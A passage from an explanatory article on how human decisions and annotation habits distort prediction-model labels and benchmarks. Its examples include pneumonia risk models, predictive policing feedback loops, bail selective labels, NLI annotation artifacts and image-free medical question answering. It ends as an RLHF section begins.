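When the assumptions hold, a common method is inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients who were less likely to get the treatment they got. Suppose the invented hospital has records of 1,000 asthmatics, of whom 50 went untreated and 10 of those died. An asthmatic had a 5% chance of going untreated, so each of the 50 counts as 1/0.05 = 20 patients. The 10 deaths become 200 among 1,000, which gives the correct untreated risk of 20%. But with only 50 untreated patients, the estimate has an uncertainty range of about 11% to 33%. And if doctors had withheld treatment only from the asthmatics who looked least ill, perhaps 3 of the 50 would have died, and the method would have given an untreated risk of 6%.

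Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, tried this method on the PREDICT data, which covered 453,451 people. It worked well for smoking, where the estimated risk after quitting was 0.70 times the risk of continuing, close to the 0.73 from published research. For people with untreated high blood pressure, however, it estimated that starting medication multiplied their cardiovascular risk by 1.16, whereas the figure from published trials was 0.73. The researchers conclude that the records almost certainly lacked some of doctors' reasons for prescribing the drugs. That is likely, but the estimate's range, from 0.69 to 1.62, is wide enough that chance could also account for the difference.

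They also tried the simpler approach of multiplying each person's ordinary predicted risk by the effect found in trials. This lowered the median risk for the blood pressure group from 3.9% to 2.9%. It avoids working out why doctors prescribed the drugs, but it assumes that the treatment works as well in ordinary practice as in the trials, and it reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. The ordinary prediction is also not quite an untreated risk, because some people in the data started treatment later.

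Methods are improving. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied several models to 4 million people in the UK and found ways to keep risk estimates consistent from one visit to the next. But these methods still depend on assumptions that researchers typically can't test fully with statistics, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains.

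### Predictions that make themselves come true

If a hospital had sent its asthmatics home, many more of them would have died than the model predicted, and anyone who compared the predictions with the outcomes could have seen the mistake. Some harmful models would pass that check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

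Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their chance of surviving six months from 20% to 40%. Patients with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance with or without it. When the hospital treats everyone, a model that ranks patients by tumour growth has an AUROC of 0.60. If the hospital then follows the model and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival falls to 20% and the AUROC rises to 0.71. The model seems to have improved because following it harms the patients for whom it predicted the worst outcomes.

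Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such cases are possible in a simple setting, where doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced, and the model divides patients into two groups using a single yes-or-no feature. In their simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects. A helpful model can also lose accuracy, because it prevents some of the outcomes it predicts. Real hospitals usually treat some patients and not others, so they cannot use these results to estimate how often this happens in practice.

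The researchers also proved that, under the same conditions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no useful difference to treatment. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs in about 10% of the patients whose risk it predicts to be 10%. If the model changes who gets an effective treatment, it changes how often those patients have the outcome, so its old predictions no longer match the actual rate.

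Retraining a model on newer records can make this problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next one. Even if the machines improve, the hospital's records will not show that these patients could now benefit.

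The opposite can happen with a model that warns of septic shock. If doctors respond to its warnings and prevent the dangerous fall in blood pressure, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it on those records could teach it that the patients it used to flag are safe, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was safe. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, although this leaves the model with less data to learn from.

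The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians can use it and compare patients' outcomes between groups. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper option that uses an existing trial of the treatment itself. Researchers pick out the patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched what the model would have recommended, and average their outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, these would be the treated patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60% survived, and the untreated patients with fast-growing ones, of whom 20% did. The average is 40%, compared with 50% if everyone had radiotherapy. The trial data would therefore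 reveal the harm before the hospital used the model, but not how often doctors would follow its advice.

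## What happens when the label is itself a human decision?

In the pneumonia and radiotherapy examples, treatment affected who died, but the records of deaths were accurate. Many labels are less reliable. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may train a model on how much their care cost, and a police department that wants to know where crime happens may train one on arrests. Spending and arrests are proxy labels, recorded quantities that developers use in place of the ones that matter. Both depend on people's decisions, so even a model that predicts arrests perfectly has partly learned where officers patrol.

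In other cases the label records the right outcome but exists only for some people. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends the money. Researchers call these selective labels. A test set drawn at random from the same data has the same faults, so testing on it doesn't reveal them.

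### Spending in place of illness

Many US health systems offer extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

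The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

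The two results are compatible because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice. The software did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem.

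To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model made those choices, though. A better guide to what a developer could achieve comes from three models that the researchers trained in the same way on different labels:

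| Label | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The model trained on chronic conditions was better at finding ill patients but worse at finding expensive ones, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

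The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions also depends partly on human decisions, because a doctor has to diagnose each one. The Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients, so the records may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the real gap was larger than the study found.

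### Arrests in place of crimes

Police records have a similar fault, but it is harder to measure because there is no full record of crimes to compare them with. To make a comparison for drug crime in Oakland, California, Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, estimated how many drug users lived in each small area by combining a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city.

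They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm uses recent recorded crime to predict the next day's crime in each place, and the places with the highest predictions get extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the survey suggested both groups used drugs at about the same rate.

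Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because surveys offered an independent measure of it. She also said that about 65% of the incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. Her answer about location is weaker, because the remaining incidents could cluster wherever people sell drugs, but only extreme clustering could explain a 200-fold difference.

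The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. It also reports that the company's founders later studied Los Angeles and found about the same rate of arrests for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but not that either followed the true pattern of crime, since analysts often use the same police records.

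### Two districts and one officer

Patrols also produce new records. Lum and Isaac simulated this by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those crimes to its data. Its predictions for the targeted places then kept rising relative to the rest of the city. The simulation shows the effect of such an increase but doesn't measure how large the increase is in practice.

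Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the process using a mathematical model with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every day the officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the district with that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

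Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, but A starts with more records because police used to patrol it more. On average, 100 days would look like this:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Days on patrol | 60 | 40 |
| Crimes found | 6 | 4 |
| Records at the end | 66 | 44 |

District A still has 60% of the records, so the new data seem to confirm that it has more crime. Chance can also shift the split early on, and nothing later corrects the shift. If each district starts with a single record, every long-run split is equally likely, from all patrols in A to all patrols in B.

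If the crime rates differ, the process eventually sends the officer to only one district. Let λ be the chance of finding a crime on a visit, and n the number of records. The chance that the next new record comes from A is

n_A × λ_A / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

The higher crime rate counts twice because a district with more crime gains records faster, and those records then attract more patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the crime rate is 10% in district A and 11% in district B. Patrols assigned in proportion to crime would spend about 52% of their time in B, but in the model B's share of patrol time tends to 100%.

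The drift can be very slow. If both districts start with 50 records, B's share would take roughly 67,000 visits to reach even 60%, which is more than 180 years for one officer. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old records, as PredPol does. In a simulation based on Oakland's two areas with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but was receiving all of them within 1,000 simulated days. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it.

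Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in A, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose a day of patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either place. On average, 100 days of patrols would then find 9 crimes in A and 1 in B, and the system would keep 0.9 from each. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs this way, its predictions varied around the correct ratio but remained noisy.

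The correction works only if officers find and record crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they stop more people per hour in A, or residents of B rarely call the police, the remaining records will still be biased.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Even if police recorded every crime accurately, the training data for a bail model would still lack some labels. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 6 commit a crime before trial. The judge jails the other 40 after hearing something in court that the records leave out, such as a threat against a witness. If the judge had released them, 20 would have committed a crime.

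A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this record. The prediction will be correct for other defendants whom the same judge released. But if a court used the model in place of the judge and released all 100 defendants, 26 would commit crimes. The judge's information might also have been worthless, in which case 10% would be right for everyone. The records fit both possibilities, and by themselves show only that the overall rate is between 6% and 46%.

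*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this problem for judges who see more than the algorithm does. The data still give a range of possible values for some measures of performance. To get a single figure, the paper must assume exchangeability and positivity, much as researchers do when they estimate risk without treatment. These assumptions rule out judges having acted on signs of risk that are missing from the records.

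Which outcomes are missing depends on more than the judge's opinion. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then either pays or stays in jail for not paying. The released group can therefore differ from the jailed group in wealth as well as in apparent danger.

When a model makes the decisions itself, its mistakes can persist. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies lenders and others who accept only applicants whose model scores reach a threshold, and who see outcomes only for those they accept. A bank will find out that its model overrates some borrowers when they default, but if the model underrates others and the bank rejects them all, it will never see the repayments that could correct the error.

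### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In 2018, a team of economists and computer scientists published a partial solution, using bail decisions in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The outcomes of defendants whom only the lenient judges release can then help estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

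Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of those released commit crimes. Strict judges release 800 of another 1,000, and 72 commit crimes. Researchers can have a model choose 100 of the lenient judges' 900 to jail, since they know which of the 900 committed crimes. If 30 of the model's 100 did, 60 of the 800 still free would have committed crimes, compared with the strict judges' 72. The model would have chosen the extra people to jail better than the strict judges did.

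This comparison requires the two groups of defendants to be alike, but the records need not contain everything a judge knows, because the lenient judges had already used their private impressions when they jailed the first 100. For the same reason, the comparison tests a model that chooses whom else to jail after a lenient judge has decided, not one that replaces judges. It also provides no information about people whom even lenient judges jail.

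In the study's best-known results, from a policy simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The main measure of crime was failure to appear in court, which depends less on police patrols than arrests do. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

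These figures rest on the stronger assumption that the jailed defendants the algorithm would release would have behaved like released defendants who look similar on paper. Researchers need this assumption because changing who goes to jail without changing the number means releasing some people whom judges jailed. If judges had good reasons that they did not record, the estimates will be too optimistic. The researchers checked for this in several ways and still concluded that the potential gains were large. Judges may also care about things the algorithm did not predict, so a decision that looks like a mistake by the algorithm's measure may serve another aim.

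### When nobody can observe the outcome

Some missing labels cannot be recovered even by finding a more lenient decision-maker. After a cardiac arrest, doctors and families may withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they expect no recovery. The patient dies, and nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examined models that predict recovery after cardiac arrest. Developers can fill in the unknown labels in several ways, each relying on assumptions that cannot be tested or are known to be false. The resulting models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes, but their predictions for other patients could differ drastically. A hospital therefore could not use test scores to choose between them, just as it could not have done so with the kidney models that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random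 seeds.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes judging models separately on patients whose outcome is known and patients whose outcome is not. Researchers use the standard measures for the first group. For the second, they compare the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened under continued treatment. This at least tests the model on patients whom the usual evaluation leaves out. But the experts may share the treating doctors' pessimism, and a model that had learned the same pessimism would then score well.

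### Faces and convictions

In some research on faces, people's decisions shape both the labels and the pictures. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, trained four classifiers on photographs of 1,856 people, nearly half of whom had criminal convictions. Their neural network was right 89.5% of the time. They said that their method was free of human observers' biases and that they had controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression.

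A conviction is itself a human judgement. Police choose whom to investigate, prosecutors choose whom to charge, and courts decide who is guilty. If any of them respond to a person's appearance, a classifier can learn their prejudice and be scored as correct for reproducing it.

Differences between the photographs could explain the high score more simply. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) argues that the accuracies in this field, which reach 97%, result from poor experimental design, because the two sets of pictures differed in other ways that matched the labels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov had already noticed that, in the examples Wu and Zhang printed, the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to be smiling faintly, while the criminals seemed to frown. A few examples cannot show what the classifiers used, but they cast doubt on Wu and Zhang's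 claim to have controlled for expression.

The same three critics disputed a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who reported that a network could often tell gay from straight people in dating-site photographs. Wang and Kosinski thought their results gave some support to a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape, though they acknowledged that their classifier also used grooming. The critics surveyed thousands of Americans and found differences in makeup, glasses and facial hair between gay and straight respondents. They also argued that camera angle could make a jaw or forehead look larger or smaller. People choose dating photographs to attract a particular audience, so a network could predict whom they hope to attract without using any information about facial bones.

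## What do the people who write datasets and test questions leave behind?

In the face studies, people chose the photographs and labels, but in many language datasets they also write the examples. Researchers usually pay crowd workers, who do short online tasks for a small fee, when they need hundreds of thousands of examples. Workers with brief instructions who want to finish quickly tend to reuse whatever worked last time, so each label ends up with its own typical wording. Researchers call this pattern an annotation artifact.

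The best-studied examples come from natural language inference. In this task, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed workers photo captions and asked them to write three sentences for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true.

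One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its three hypotheses were that at least three people were on the dock, that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and that she was not taking money for them. A writer can turn almost any caption into hypotheses in the same three ways, by making it vaguer, adding a motive or adding "not".

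### Answering without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on just the hypotheses, without the premises. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 35.4%. If the labels depended only on how each hypothesis relates to its premise, the classifier could not have predicted them from the hypotheses alone.

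Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test, now known as a partial-input baseline, on ten datasets. Their model beat the most common label on six of them. Here are five of the ten:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
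| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Software filled in templates | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | Software swapped words in the premise | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The gains over always guessing the most common label were proportionally largest where workers had written the hypotheses. Accuracy was twice that baseline on SNLI, more than 50% higher on MultiNLI, and about a third higher on SPR. Poliak and colleagues found that every SNLI hypothesis with "Nobody" was a contradiction, as were 88% of those with "sleeping" and 84% of those with "cat". Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photograph, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote about cats because so many captions were about dogs.

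The task's designers probably contributed too. Their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field. Both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

These correlations depend on how people produced the text. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

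However, a high score without the premise doesn't always indicate a shortcut. Many SPR hypotheses state that somebody or something in an event was sentient. Anyone can guess that this is true of "experts" and false of "the campaign", and Poliak and colleagues treat such guesses as knowledge of the world. In FN+, by contrast, the software had sometimes put in a word that didn't fit, which made the sentence ungrammatical, and the model seems to have been detecting the bad grammar. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses the model had correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labeled as not entailed.

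Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that read both sentences used the artifacts. They split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had labeled incorrectly. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models relied heavily on artifacts. But 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would give, on examples where the wording had misled the hypothesis-only classifier, so this model was probably using the premise as well.

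These scores are from 2018, and the models are long out of date. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

### Sentences that share their words

Workers also wrote true sentences by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model can therefore do well by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap.

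McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect whether models assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. It also tests for two narrower versions of this overlap rule. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of the sentence pairs in HANS. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The MultiNLI training data contained 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

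The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on the ordinary test. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, most of their scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the pairs that swapped subject and object right. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well on both kinds of answer, so difficulty alone can't explain the models' pattern. Memorisation can't explain it either, because the researchers had generated new sentences. When they added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, so the main fault was in the original training data.

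HANS probably exaggerates how often the rule causes mistakes in practice. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It scored 56.2% on those from HANS and 93.6% on those from MultiNLI. The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a model may fail on them because the grammar is unfamiliar.

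### Recognising who wrote the question

A few people often write most of a dataset, so their personal habits can matter as much as habits that workers share. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that recorded who had written each example. In OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 84 workers wrote 5,457 examples, and one worker wrote 24% of them.

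Adding to each example the ID of the worker who wrote it raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. On CommonsenseQA, another question set, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a gain that could be due to chance. An ID could help if, say, one worker usually made the correct answer the longest.

Models don't normally get the writer's ID, but they can often infer the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five workers who wrote the most examples in each dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the workers in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those in MultiNLI.

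They then tested BERT on workers whose examples it had not trained on. In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split for all five groups of workers they tested. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some workers just wrote harder questions, the researchers moved between 10% and 30% of a productive worker's examples into the training set, which should have made little difference if the questions were inherently hard. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets but barely changed on MultiNLI. The models had apparently done worse on the question-answering datasets because they had not learned the worker's style, although accuracy would also rise if the worker kept writing about the same facts.

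Whole datasets can also be recognised from the models trained on them. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model associated words with each label, and used this to infer which datasets the model had been trained on. These associations reflect a dataset's subject matter as well as its annotators' habits, so the result doesn't show how much the annotators contributed.

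### Is every single-word clue spurious?

The word "cat" is clearly a spurious sign of contradiction, but "amazing" in a film review is a harder case. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and works out the meaning from how the words combine. In an ideal dataset with two labels, each label would therefore be equally likely given any single word.

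They also modelled how people's habits spoil this balance. Suppose a writer thinks of examples from a balanced source but, whenever a certain word comes up with the negative label, discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. The share of examples with that word that are positive is then

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the share is 55.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. With 100 uses of the word, 55.6% is only 1.1 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 uses, it is 11 standard errors above.

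Gardner and colleagues turned this into a statistical test and found far more suspicious words in SNLI than earlier researchers had, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to". They then gave a trained model single words as input. The 50 words most strongly linked to a label raised the model's predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 least linked words did. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect within full sentences may differ.

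Three papers in 2022 objected to treating all these correlations alike. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines reviewers who love pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" leaves a review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The pizza correlation would not hold among people who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. A word can also matter without predicting anything by itself. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative reviews contained a negation, "delicious" would be equally common in both, yet removing the "not" from "not delicious" would still reverse the meaning.

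Joshi and colleagues distinguish words that are irrelevant to the label from words that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. Changing the director's name in a film review doesn't change the review's sentiment, so a model should ignore the name. But a reader needs the "not" in "The differential will not grow" to see that the sentence contradicts a premise about growth, so a model should use "not" together with the rest of the sentence. In SNLI, "not" predicts contradiction both because of what it means and because workers overused it.

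Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) question whether balancing single words across labels would work in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. In a toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the four pairs and still misjudge "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would leave longer phrases unbalanced, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. It would also remove useful defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

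Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, so part of the dispute is about what a dataset is for. Their definition still seems too broad, because it puts "amazing" and "cat" in the same category. Their test is better used for screening, to list the words that predict a label. A person who knows how the workers wrote the examples then has to decide which of those correlations would hold in other data.

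### Multiple-choice answers without the question

Developers often compare language models using multiple-choice tests, and here too a model can answer with part of the input missing. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three widely used tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA 2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with four options per question. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a program wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have recognised the correct answers by their human style of writing.

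The researchers considered three explanations:

- Memorised answers. They gave the models the question but left the options blank, removed them or made all four identical. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the most common letter. This rules out exact memorisation, but not a model that had seen the same questions with the options in another order.
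- Clues in single options. They had the models judge each option separately. On two of the tests this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models must have been comparing them. On HellaSwag, two models did better with separate options.
- Guessing the question. They had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This scored about as well as answering directly. In 43 cases LLaMA 2 chose the right answer after writing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.

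The scores therefore reflect both shortcuts and reasonable inference, and the models tested are now old. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) repeated the test with 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their reasoning included recalling facts and eliminating options as well as spotting patterns. In one case, a model picked the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct answer to a kitchen item, the model could no longer identify it from the options alone. Such edits are stronger evidence of how a model chose its answer than its written reasoning, which may not be accurate.

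*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that checks tests for flaws, has models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It uses this to try to tell automatically whether a model took a shortcut or inferred the question. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model has used a shortcut if it picks the can because it is the only drink, but it has come much closer to answering the question if it works out that the question is probably about recycling.

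### Medical image questions without the image

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and researchers can test them by taking the picture away. *SurgCheck* (2026) did this with a model it had trained further on questions about surgery, and also reworded the questions to remove clues to the answer.

| Question about | Original question with image | Original question, no image | Reworded question with image |
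|---|---|---|---|
| The surgical action | 79.4 | 72.6 | 29.7 |
| The target of the action | 52.6 | 47.8 | 36.9 |

Removing the image lowered the model's score by only 5 to 7 points, while rewording the questions lowered it far more. The model was clearly relying on the wording, but we can't tell from these scores whether it had learned general clues or memorised particular questions, because rewording would make either strategy fail. The model did depend on the image for questions that required spatial reasoning.

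Other models rely more on the image. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B scored 53.9% on four-option medical questions with the image and 36.5% without it. Random guessing would score 25%, so the text alone helped somewhat, but the image helped more. Two other models fell to 21.9% without the image, apparently because they kept choosing the same answer position.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared a text-only model, MedGemma-27B-text, with models that were also given the X-rays. The text-only model scored 55.3%, only slightly more than the 52.0% for always answering "no", and 14.1 points less than Gemma-4-26B, which used the images. Of the 2,548 questions, 572 could legitimately be answered from the text alone, so the researchers scored the other 1,976 separately and checked whether models changed their answers when given an X-ray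 with the opposite finding.

A model that ignores the image can also look reliable. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured whether rephrasing a question changed medical models' answers. MedGemma-27B's answers rarely changed, but they also stayed the same 84% to 89% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image. Some of the model's consistency may have come from relying on the text.

How people write questions can greatly affect how well models answer them without the image. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) introduced a set of questions about CT and MRI scans and tested several models on it without the scans. The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. They scored 2% to 10% on open-ended questions, compared with 11.5% to 33% on two older medical sets, and fell to the 25% expected from guessing on multiple-choice questions. The researchers attribute the higher scores on the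 older sets to clues in the wording. But those sets had been public for years, so some models may have seen the answers in training, and text-only scores can't distinguish between these two causes.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Developers train chatbots partly on collections of instructions, which people often build by fitting many examples into a few fixed sentence templates. A subject can then become linked to a particular sentence structure. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn this link. They trained OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 artificial examples in which each type of fact, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, had its own structure. They then changed the words, the structure or both. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion adjustable numbers:

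| Wording | Accuracy with the usual structure | Accuracy with another subject's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same grammatical types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well with antonyms, which changed the meaning, as with synonyms, but much worse when the sentence structure belonged to another subject. This is good evidence of a shortcut based on structure. A model that had memorised that Paris goes with France would have scored well in every row and both columns, and memorising whole prompts would have helped only with the original wording. But the model also needed a fairly normal sentence. Accuracy with random words was low, so the paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is not typical.

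The evidence about finished models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on judging the sentiment of tweets. They couldn't confirm that it had trained on the templates they used, so they classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. With synonyms, accuracy was 69% for familiar templates and 36% for the others. But the model had already failed on all the others with their original wording, so any model with inconsistent answers would show some drop. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

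## What do language models learn from the people who rate them?

Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' answers. A rater may choose an answer because it is correct, but also because it is long, neatly laid out, confident or flattering. The training data record only the choice, so any of these reasons can affect how the chatbot writes.

### How a choice becomes a reward

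A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and then to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

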